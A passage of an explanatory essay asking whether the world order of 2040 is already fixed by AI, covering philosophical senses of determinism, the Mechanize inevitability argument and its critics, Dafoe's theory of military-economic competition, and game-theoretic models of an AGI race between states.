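# Is the world order of 2040 already determined, or can people still choose it?

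## What it would mean for the world order of 2040 to be predetermined

A world order is the distribution of power among states and other powerful actors, and the rules and institutions through which they deal with one another. Much of the argument about the order of 2040 concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Some people think that the technology and the competition to build it already settle who will hold power in 2040 and on what terms. Others think that governments, companies and voters can still decide most of this. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "predetermined" has several meanings, and evidence that the order is predetermined in one sense may not show that it is predetermined in another.

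A world order is defined by who holds power, what rules bind them, and how they settle their conflicts. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held most of the world's military power. The Charter of the United Nations and a growing set of arms control treaties loosely bound them, and they settled their conflicts by bargaining under the threat of nuclear war and by fighting through allies in poorer countries. These parts can vary separately. For example, the United States and China could be about equally strong in 2040 with or without a treaty under which they inspect each other's data centres. The definition is not limited to states, because a company that owned the best AI systems might also hold more power than most states.

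Many predictions about 2040 rely on the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Other writers use the term more loosely. In *Making AI Inevitable*, for example, Fisher and Severini (2025) require only that a system match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and they make no claim to a very precise definition. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. In December 2026, the best of these often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

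### Cause, fate, prediction and control

People who talk about a determined future tend to conflate four claims: that every event has a cause, that the outcome will happen whatever anyone does, that someone can predict it, and that someone can control it.

Metaphysical determinism is a stricter version of the idea that every event has a cause. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the claim that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterward. "The way things are" has to include the whole universe. For example, starlight that was outside the solar system a month ago may arrive tomorrow and tempt someone to linger outdoors, so the state of the solar system a month ago did not fix what that person would do. If determinism is true, the state of the universe in 1900 fixed the world order of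 2040, but it did so through everything that happened in between, including elections, orders for computer chips and treaty signings. Determinism therefore gives no reason to think that elections and treaties make no difference. Philosophers disagree about whether determinism is true, but the answer hardly matters to the dispute about AI.

Fatalism about an outcome is the much more discouraging claim that it will come whatever anyone does. (Philosophers usually use the word differently, for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do, as Hugh Rice explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*.) The claim is hard to make sense of when applied to all outcomes at once, because actions are themselves events and have effects. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, calls the idea that choice and action have no influence on future events "barely coherent"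 on the face of it. But the claim makes sense for a single outcome, such as tomorrow's sunrise, which will happen whatever any parliament decides.

People's actions could still matter if the world order of 2040 were predetermined, though it is easy to infer otherwise. An ancient puzzle, the Idle Argument, makes that inference about illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, the doctor will not help. So there is no use in seeing one. Chrysippus, a Greek philosopher of the third century BC, replied that you may be fated to recover *as a result of* seeing the doctor, and Rice thinks this reply is exactly right. It applies equally to diplomacy. Suppose the laws of nature have already fixed that the great powers will be at peace in 2040. They may be at peace because negotiators struck a bargain in 2031. A negotiator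 who stayed at home because the outcome was already fixed would have overlooked that the negotiations could be part of what brings it about.

Another argument for fatalism starts from truth. Either China will be the strongest state in 2040 or it will not. One of those two predictions seems to be true already, so it seems that nobody can now make it false. Aristotle discussed an argument of this kind, with a sea battle as the example. Conee (2005), in *Fatalism*, finds an ambiguity in it. Necessarily, if a prediction is true, then it is true, but that is trivial. The fatalist needs the stronger claim that a true prediction *has to be* true, and Conee sees no reason to believe it. Rice doubts that the argument rests on so simple a mistake. He suspects an assumption behind it, that something in the world today must make today's prediction true. One can reject that too, because the events that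 make a prediction true lie in the future. On either diagnosis, the fact that some description of 2040 will turn out correct does not limit what anyone can do about it.

Determinism is also different from predictability. Hoefer points out that a system may obey exact laws and still be unpredictable to anyone living in the world, since in chaotic systems tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace blurred this distinction when he pictured determinism as an intelligence that knew every force and position and could calculate the whole future from them. Prediction also doesn't require determinism. Nobody can predict when a particular uranium atom will decay, but a physicist can predict very accurately what share of a large lump will decay in a century.

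Whether an outcome is fated, whether it is predictable and whether anyone controls it are also separate questions. If a great volcano erupts in 2038, the eruption was bound to happen whatever people did, even though nobody could have predicted the year. Monday morning's traffic jam is predictable, but it happens because thousands of people drive to work, and no single driver can prevent it. A president deciding whether to sign a treaty controls whether the country joins, though outsiders may be unable to predict the decision. Only fatalism and control are strictly incompatible, because nobody can control an outcome that will happen whatever they do. The traffic jam is probably the most useful comparison for AI. A race between states might be easy to predict because each participant's behaviour is easy to predict, but that would not make it inevitable in the way a sunrise is.

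Even if fatalism is false, people may not be able to choose the world order of 2040. An outcome is contingent if it could have been otherwise had earlier events or choices differed, and not all events are choices. Conee writes that open possibilities are "open to choice or chance", and gives the example of two uranium atoms in exactly the same condition, one of which decays while the other does not. In politics, if two powers were level in AI, an earthquake that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories could determine which of them led in 2040. That result would be contingent, but citizens in 2026 have no say over it.

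### Three senses of technological determinism

Most people who call AI inevitable hold some form of technological determinism, rather than the view that the state of the universe in 1900 fixed everything that followed. Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic, largely fixes the shape of society, or both. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. In a 1967 article, the economist Robert Heilbroner saw that the remark raises the questions of why technology develops in the order it does and how far it then shapes society. The answers can differ, since inventions might arrive in a fixed order while societies use them quite differently.

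The political scientist Bruce Bimber, a contributor to Smith's volume, sorted the accounts that go by this name into three.

On the *nomological* account (from the Greek for "law"), the laws of nature and the existing state of technology leave only one possible course of social change, which culture and politics cannot change.

On the *normative* account, technology seems to run by itself because a society has adopted efficiency and productivity as its standards and no longer asks whether the results are good. A government that judges AI policy only by speed will always think it has no choice, but this is because of its standard, which it could change.

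The *unintended consequences* account holds that people choose freely but don't control the effects of their choices. For example, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, hoped in 1999 that it would bring more understanding and harmony. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts that the Web's effects included financial scams, false claims and new ways for governments to watch their citizens.

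Bimber thought that only the nomological account deserves to be called technological determinism. In the normative account, people's attitudes drive change, and unforeseen effects follow from all sorts of human action, whether or not it involves technology. He was right to be strict, because only the nomological account would leave nothing to decide about 2040. It is also the hardest to defend. According to Smith, historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally regard them as social products that can be democratically controlled. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly objects that determinist accounts of AI understate the role of institutions and interests, but it grants that physical and energy limits will almost certainly constrain future systems. So some things about AI may be fixed and others not.

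### What exactly might be fixed

A person can be a determinist about one feature of a technology and not about the next. For AGI there are at least five to keep apart:

- whether it comes at all;
- when it comes, since an AGI built in 2028 would have twelve years to change the order of 2040 and one built in 2045 would have none;
- in what form, for instance as a few systems in guarded data centres or as cheap copies that anyone can download;
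- who holds it, whether one state, several rivals, a handful of companies or nearly everybody;
- what institutions do with it, including the rules they write for its use in war, policing and trade.

The atomic bomb shows how much room there can be between these levels. Physics determined that a chain reaction in uranium was possible, but when the first bomb was built and which country had it first depended a good deal on a decision in Washington. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written chiefly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. The warning led in time to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Technology and Society notes that Germany, whose efforts had prompted the alarm, never mounted a sustained programme. Nothing about uranium required the 1968 treaty that recognises five nuclear-weapon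 states and forbids its other members to have the bomb.

Confidence about AI usually concerns the top of the list. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be more certain that a technological "Singularity" would come than about how it would happen. Fisher and Severini separate "strong" believers like Vinge, who consider a transformation by AI inevitable, from "weak" ones, who call it likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom belongs with the weak believers because he makes the outcome conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible. Even the strong claim doesn't cover who will hold the technology, whereas a world order consists mostly of the last two items on the list.

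Politicians do not always keep the levels apart. In a video of October 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders said that everybody agrees AI will transform the world, but that people strongly disagree about what the impacts will be and who will benefit. Technology and Society criticises this statement for treating AI as an outside force to which people can only adapt. The criticism is fair about the form of the technology, which Sanders does not discuss. It is less fair about the impacts and who benefits, because he goes on to propose a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy, so he does not seem to think the outcome is settled.

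*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that industry witnesses at United States Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 frequently suggested that the development of AI was unavoidable, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded from this that attempts to pause or curb it were unfeasible. A pause may well be unfeasible, but showing that requires an argument about governments and companies, not just the claim that AI is coming.

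### Leverage, with invented numbers

What a decision-maker needs to know about 2040 is how much a decision would change it. *Leverage* is the amount by which the probability of an outcome changes when an actor chooses one feasible course instead of another:

leverage = P(outcome, given the policy) − P(outcome, without the policy)

In this example, the outcome is a cooperative order, in which the great powers follow common rules on AI and settle their disputes without war. The policy is an early agreement among these powers to inspect one another's data centres. The numbers below are invented.

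| Imaginary world | Probability with the policy | Probability without it | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ruled by chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Open to choice | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the fixed world, cooperation still fails one time in ten, but nobody's choice affects whether it does. In the world of chance, the future is undetermined, but the policy is just as useless. People have a reason to negotiate for a cooperative order only in the last world.

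A forecast alone is not enough to distinguish these worlds. Suppose a forecaster in the world open to choice gives governments a 50 per cent chance of adopting the policy. The forecast for a cooperative order is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as in the world of chance. However good forecasters' records are, a forecast of 50 per cent could mean either that nobody can influence the outcome or that it depends greatly on what governments do next.

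People also don't have to know which world they are in before acting. Someone who thought the three worlds equally likely would put the policy's expected leverage at 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. That might justify a cheap policy but not a ruinously expensive one.

Leverage always belongs to a particular actor. A coalition of states might have leverage of 0.4 while each member, acting alone, has almost none, like the driver in the traffic jam. An actor can also have leverage without control. If a government cannot tell which of its two courses would help and picks blindly, the chance of a cooperative order is again 0.5, as in the world of chance. Bimber's unintended consequences reduce control in this way, because they keep people from knowing which way their choices push.

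### Four views of 2040

Four views differ on how much influence people still have over the world order of 2040, and on who has it. The first is that technology follows a fixed path and carries society along with it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds this view in essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The second is that rivalry between states leaves them little choice, because a state that declines a useful technology risks losing to one that adopts it. The third, contrary to both, is that people and institutions decide what technology becomes. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) says that human choices govern which technologies people develop and adopt. The fourth is that the future is open now but may soon be fixed through what Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, calls technological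 lock-in, where a limited set of actors can force later generations onto a particular technological path.

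## The view that technology follows a fixed path

The idea that technology follows a fixed path is much older than its application to AI. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) argued that the steam-mill came after the hand-mill because the technical conquest of nature has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". On this account, a society must master steam before it can reach hydroelectric power, and live with electricity before it can reach nuclear power. He limited the claim to the technology of production and to societies that want to develop it.

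Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of whether technology follows a fixed path, so he offered three suggestive pieces of evidence. First, inventors in different places often make the same discovery at about the same time, as if they were working along a common frontier. Second, technology seems to advance without leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to draw power from the atom in 1700. Third, he thought many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do in 25 or even 50 years. The second and third points don't show very much. If technology never leaps, inventions must have prerequisites, but it could still advance step by step along many different paths. And Heilbroner himself cites a catalogue of forecasters' mistakes, which weakens the point about prediction.

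Heilbroner's explanation of the sequence is stronger. Inventors need knowledge, but they also need industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was no more than an expensive toy. A profitable engine needed large iron cylinders, accurate enough for a piston to fit, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble getting them in the eighteenth century. Metalworking and toolmaking had to develop first, and both depended on a slow accumulation of capital. Even a genius cannot skip these steps, which is why Heilbroner thought Charles Babbage's calculating machine was "born too soon".

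Heilbroner was more cautious about what machines do to society. A technology needs a certain kind of workforce. Craftsmen with hand-mills could work at home at varying hours, while a steam-mill needed operatives who came to the factory and kept to its timetable. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist. He concluded that nobody could say whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", though he was sure it would bring the technician and the bureaucrat.

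Heilbroner also thought that technical change had become a force of its own only under particular conditions. Before the rise of markets and private property, no institution had systematically steered inventors towards production. Once markets did so, new techniques spread because they were profitable, and the process looked impersonal and automatic to the people living through it. He therefore treated technological determinism as a problem of one historical period, in which markets had unleashed technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. Brian Martin's review of the 1994 volume *Does Technology Drive History?* describes Heilbroner's later chapter in it as a retreat to a "soft determinism" in which technology and society shape each other.

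If markets make technical change regular, its path is fixed only to the extent that incentives are. Heilbroner gives the example of the system of interchangeable parts, which manufacturers introduced in France and then independently in England. The system did not catch on in either country, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States mainly because the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

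### Everything possible, eventually

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom proposed a broader claim, the technological completion conjecture, as he calls it. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development efforts continue.

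The conjecture applies only while scientific research as a whole continues, so it could still be true if a nuclear war ended science in 2035. But it would be false if every government permanently banned one technology and the ban held while other research continued. The conjecture therefore includes a political prediction, that no such ban will last, as well as a claim about physics.

The word "eventually" makes the conjecture much less useful for thinking about 2040. Someone who accepts it could expect AGI in 2030 or in 2300. The conjecture also leaves the order of inventions open, so a society might develop defences against a dangerous technology before or after the technology itself.

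### The Mechanize argument

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, has a version that is specifically about AI. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation". All three came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022 to study AI and forecast its effects, as Fortune reported. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way and slow it, but it will still reach the valley floor. Their argument has four steps:

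1. Every technology has prerequisites, and people usually discover it soon after those prerequisites exist.
2. Societies may delay or regulate a technology that gives a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute, but they cannot forgo it.
3. AI that fully replaces human labour is a technology of this kind.
4. So somebody will build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

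Barnett and colleagues base the claim about prerequisites partly on simultaneous inventions and on similarities between civilisations that had no contact. They also give an example from AI, inferring from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

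Two years is a short lag, but OpenAI needed more than computing power. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago points to several decisions that sped up the field. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donors who did not expect a return. With different decisions, the lag might have been five or ten years. That is very little in the history of civilisation but a large part of the time left before 2040.

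The United States came close to giving up nuclear power, an apparent counterexample to the claim that societies cannot forgo some technologies. Barnett and colleagues answer that it could do so because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams also produce energy at a similar cost. They think nuclear weapons are the better test. These are orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional weapons, so nothing else could replace them, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

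Human cloning is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain, and they concede that it looks like a genuine counterexample. They answer that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country much of a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. So for them to call a technology unstoppable, it must be irreplaceable and must also give an advantage quickly.

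Drago's best point against the test is that people can create substitutes. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on cost. Governments and investors funded renewable energy anyway, and now it is competitive. So a technology may lack a substitute today partly because of what people have chosen to fund. For AI, the substitute would be tools that make human workers more productive without replacing them.

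Barnett and colleagues think tools that need a human operator will lose in the long run to machines that don't. In their housework example, someone has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with no people. As long as each task needs a person, the number of people limits how much gets done. This argument is persuasive for cleaning and much other work, but less so for offices that people might want a human to hold even if machines were more efficient. A country could probably keep human judges and ministers without falling far behind its rivals, and those offices matter more to a world order than most jobs do.

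### What the view would settle about 2040

Even if AI able to replace nearly all human labour is unstoppable, people could still have choices beyond whether to hasten it. The argument would establish that AGI will come and that it will replace workers rather than just assist them. It would leave open when AGI arrives, who controls it and what rules they make. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay it. They give no year for full automation, so they could be entirely right about the eventual outcome even if most people still have jobs in 2040.

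At one point they go further and write that certain "technological and social structures must emerge at given developmental stages", noting that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had a monarch, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. But they do not say what kind of government goes with a fully automated economy, and more recent history suggests that technology does not closely determine government. In 1940 the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union had broadly similar industrial technology and very different governments.

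A fixed set of technologies also does not guarantee that people will fare well. Barnett and colleagues expect material abundance, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Keller objects in *Water Above the Ocean* that they offer no evidence or argument for this. Unusually for a critic, Keller accepts a good deal of technological determinism and worries about AI for that reason.

Keller thinks that how a society produces things predicts much of its character. Rice farmers need irrigation that a large group pays for and controls, while a family can manage a wheat farm. Physical strength was valued less in societies that farmed with hoes than in those that farmed with ploughs, so women did more of the valuable work and the societies were less patriarchal. Rulers of countries rich in natural resources tend to concentrate on controlling those resources and have less reason to treat people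 well. Keller fears that AI will have a similar effect. If a government no longer needs its citizens' labour, those citizens have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power people keep when their work has no economic value, and Keller writes that "neither is a good bet".

The comparison with natural resources is not conclusive, since Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and if that is why it stayed one, the institutions a country has when automation arrives could make a large difference to how its people live afterwards.

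Keller also argues that someone who correctly predicts an inevitable outcome can still miss most of what matters to the people who live through it, because the outcome can come about in very different ways. Britain was too small to keep its empire for ever, so its colonies would eventually become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully. In India, independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

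Keller still does not want the United States to halt AI progress on its own. Delay also harms people, including those whom self-driving cars or new medicines would have saved. But Keller objects to speeding up because it gives societies less time to prepare and so raises every risk of the transition. Barnett and colleagues would need to show that the benefits of speeding up outweigh the added risk.

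### Whether anything could count against it

Drago argues that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable. If a powerful technology appears, defenders of the thesis can count it as a success. If nobody builds a technology that seemed possible, they can say that its advantage was not decisive, or that someone will build it later. Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of narrowing their claim. They begin by saying that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later defend this only for technologies with an overwhelming advantage.

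Their treatment of cloning is open to the charge, because they explain why it does not count only after seeing that nobody has done it. People may be similarly tempted to dismiss awkward cases from the distant past, such as the Mesoamerican peoples who put wheels on toys but not on carts. *No True Scotland*, a blog essay on which civilisations count as technological, accepts that recent societies may teach us more about our own, but objects to excluding surprising cases just because they are premodern or obscure.

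The best answer is to judge the advantage before knowing the outcome. Barnett and colleagues point to how good the substitutes are and how soon the technology would be useful, and anyone can assess both in advance. Physicists could estimate the power of an atomic bomb before anyone had built one. A historian could therefore list the technologies that experts at the time expected to give a quick and irreplaceable advantage, and count how many every capable country gave up. Several such cases would seriously weaken the thesis. So the view is testable, even if its defenders have not tested it this way.

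To be testable, the claim would also need a deadline. A prediction that somebody will build labour-replacing AI within five years of its becoming feasible could turn out to be false before 2040. Without a deadline, the prediction could not be proved false, however long governments held back.

### Recruiting for the inevitable

*The future of AI is already written* ends by inviting readers to "help accelerate the inevitable" and announcing that Mechanize is hiring software engineers. Karl Marx also wrote a pamphlet to bring about a workers' revolution that he considered a law of history, and John Calvin preached to people whose salvation or damnation he believed God had already decided. Drago thinks that someone who really believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it. He suspects that Mechanize needs recruits to believe in inevitability because very few people can advance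 the frontier of AI. Meta reportedly had to add half a billion dollars to a billion-dollar offer before one researcher accepted.

People can consistently work for something they believe is bound to happen. A scientist who is certain that somebody will eventually cure a disease still has a good reason to look for the cure, because patients are dying in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues reason similarly when they say that medical advances could extend the lives of billions of people alive today. Rosalind Williams, a contributor to Smith's volume, wants readers to ask whose interests technological determinism serves. Barnett and colleagues' commercial interest is a good reason to check their argument carefully, but it cannot show that the argument is wrong.

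But if a start-up can bring full automation forward by hiring engineers, then it can influence the date, and so may engineers who refuse to join and governments that restrict the work. Barnett and colleagues would also bear some responsibility for the effects of an earlier arrival. Keller writes that people who speed AI up should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity". If their efforts brought full automation in 2032 instead of 2042, governments would have ten fewer years to decide how people without jobs would live and what power they would keep.

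## The view that competition between states leaves little choice

Mechanize's founders hold that societies cannot forgo a technology that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage. This is plausible only if countries compete, because a country with no rivals could forgo the technology and would merely be poorer than it might have been. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has described how competition could make the claim true, in a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism.

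Opponents of technological determinism used to say that a technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe, who by then worked on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, answered in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

### How competition selects among societies

Societies organise work, schooling and war differently, often for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Some of these arrangements happen to bring more wealth or military power than others. A society that adopts one that brings more grows stronger, and its rivals have to copy the arrangement or lose resources to that society. After enough rounds, most of the remaining societies have the arrangements that bring power, whether or not anybody wanted them. A historian who looks only at the survivors will get the impression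 that technology determined how people live.

Most governments copy rivals without first losing a war. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash. A general staff runs a similar test when it asks what would happen if a neighbour had better artillery. So competition can shape a country's choices even during a long peace.

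The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states live in anarchy, with no authority above them to protect them, and therefore tend to imitate their most successful rivals. Anarchy also produces the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself threaten others, who respond in kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research institute RAND, explain in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the dilemma is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. AI seems to be a bad case, because a system that finds the holes in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

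Dafoe limits the claim to large scales. Scholars who study a technology up close, in the meetings where people designed it, usually find choices and accidents, while those who study whole civilisations over centuries usually find patterns that nobody chose. He thinks both can be right. In his analogy, wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on a pond, but sea levels around the world follow the Moon. Someone who studies ripples would be wrong to dismiss the Moon because its effect is invisible in a pond.

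Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place, paid them not to make guns, and kept to a feudal way of life for about two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannons and demanded trade. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration and a government determined to modernise. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island.

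The case supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also shows how much the conclusion depends on the length of time considered. One could reasonably say that competition decided the outcome in Japan between 1600 and 1900, yet for the fourteen years after 1700 the government could do much as it liked about guns. The world order of 2040 is also fourteen years away, so a theory that holds over centuries may not help much in predicting it unless AI makes selection much faster.

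### How fast selection could work by 2040

A simple calculation gives an idea of the speed required. Suppose that the societies that adopt some practice hold 10 per cent of world output in 2026 and that their economies grow faster than the rest by *g* a year. With continuous growth, the ratio of their output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by *e* to the power *gt* after *t* years. Their share is then

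share = 0.1*e*^(*gt*) ÷ (0.1*e*^(*gt*) + 0.9)

| Growth advantage | Share of world output in 2040 | Years until adopters hold half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points a year | 14% | 73 |
| 10 percentage points a year | 31% | 22 |
| 30 percentage points a year | 88% | 7 |

A growth advantage of 3 points is very large by historical standards and would transform the world over a century, but it would hardly change the ranking of the powers by 2040. With an advantage of 30 points, societies that declined the practice would become economically marginal before 2040. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much faster AI lets its adopters grow.

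Estimates of this differ widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the total gain in productivity from AI at no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, which would leave the adopters' share at about 10 per cent. Abraham and colleagues quote a much higher estimate, under which AI would be worth up to 17.1 to 25.6 trillion dollars a year worldwide, compared with world output of a little over 100 trillion in 2023. If the adopters' output rose by the same proportion over fourteen years, their annual growth would be one to two percentage points higher, and they would hold 11 or 12 per cent of the total in 2040. Besiroglu and Erdil, two of Mechanize's founders, argued in 2023 that AI able to replace workers across the economy could plausibly make it grow about ten times as fast, though they thought high confidence unwarranted. That would be close to the bottom row of the table. All of these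 estimates are older than the AI systems of 2026, and they differ mostly over whether AI will assist workers or replace them.

The calculation also assumes that the gap in growth lasts for fourteen years. One would normally expect rivals to copy the leader and close the gap, but RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes how they might fail to. In this scenario, a country with an early lead in AGI uses the technology across its economy, reinvests the proceeds in better AI, and pulls further ahead until its temporary lead becomes permanent dominance.

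Even then, a state that fell behind would not necessarily be conquered. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make a disarming first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, or provide a perfect defence against its missiles. Nobody could test such a strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. Even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Dafoe himself says that wars are rare and that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

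This is a serious problem for the view that selection will have eliminated the states that decline AI by the year 2040. It is less of a problem for claims about how power will be distributed. If China kept its nuclear weapons but its share of world output fell by three quarters, the world order would be very different even though no one had conquered China. A non-nuclear state has less protection, unless a nuclear power is willing to defend it.

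### A race between two states

Governments that expect a rival to overtake them may race long before any selection happens. Whether they are right to race depends on what they could win, how dangerous racing is, and what they expect the other side to do.

Suppose that two equally capable states each choose whether to race towards AGI or hold back. A state that races alone wins a prize worth *V*. If both race, each has half a chance of winning. Any race, with one runner or two, brings a disaster with probability *p*, and the disaster costs both states *D*. If both hold back, each gets *R*. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth *V* − *pD* and restraint is worth *R*, so restraint is the best reply to restraint when

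*p* ≥ (*V* − *R*) ÷ *D*

With *V* = 10, *R* = 4 and *D* = 30, the threshold is 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2. These invented numbers illustrate how the game changes when the danger passes the threshold.

| What the two states do | Value to a state if *p* = 0.1 | Value to a state if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 7 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | −4 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −3 | −9 |

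When *p* is 0.1, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. People are in effect claiming that the race has this structure when they say that "we" must build AGI because otherwise "they" will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points this out and then disputes the claim.

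When *p* is 0.3, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, since 4 is better than 1, and race if it expects its rival to race, since −4 is better than −9. Both holding back and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing course alone. Two governments that both understand the danger could still end up racing, because each fears that the other will.

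In the example with *p* at 0.3, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5 per cent likely to do the same. If *p* is 0.5, the threshold falls to about 36 per cent. Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, but a state still needs some assurance that its rival will hold back.

Monitoring can help by reducing what a state can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on building controls into AI chips, notes that if the other side finds out quickly, a state that breaks an agreement may have only about an even chance of winning the race that follows. In the example, a cheater would then expect *V* ÷ 2 instead of *V*, and the threshold would fall from 0.2 to about 0.03. Fast detection would make mutual restraint stable at all but very low levels of danger, but it would not help two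 states that were already racing.

### Whether one state's restraint makes anyone safer

When a rival is already racing, the size of the disaster does not affect a state's decision to join. The state faces the same risk of losing *D* either way, and joining gives it a 50% chance of gaining *V*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result with a different model and contrasts it with the Cold War. A nuclear power that refrained from striking first could expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gave it a stronger reason to wait. In the paper's AGI race, waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe, so the prospect of a worse one does not deter states from racing.

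The argument depends heavily on that assumption. A second racer could make disaster more likely, for example if each side then cut its safety testing. In the example, a state should stay out of the race, even when its rival is racing, if joining would add more than 5 ÷ 30, or about 17 percentage points, to the probability of disaster.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model in which one state's caution does count. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses to make its systems safe may still win in the end, and if it does, everyone is safer. They measure the cost of losing control of AI against the benefit of winning safely. For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is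 feasible, their formulas give two thresholds:

- If the cost is below about 1.6 times the benefit, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races.

The middle range is wide, which again makes trust important. If the states in the model are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the paper's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but anyone can check the algebra. It is uncertain how governments would actually value the outcomes.

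*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar three-way division from different assumptions. In its model, two companies choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at middling risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk only pacing is. The leader can lower the danger by itself because its systems alone determine the risk until the other company catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. They find pacing harder to sustain when companies can hide their best systems for a while, since a cheater can build a bigger lead before the other side responds.

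So how much choice states have depends a good deal on where the danger from AI would come from. If any racing state could cause the same catastrophe, one state's restraint achieves little and its government has an excuse for racing. If the danger comes chiefly from the state in front, that state has a choice even without an agreement. But it can't be sure which is true, especially if it doesn't know how close the others are.

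### RAND's models of the race

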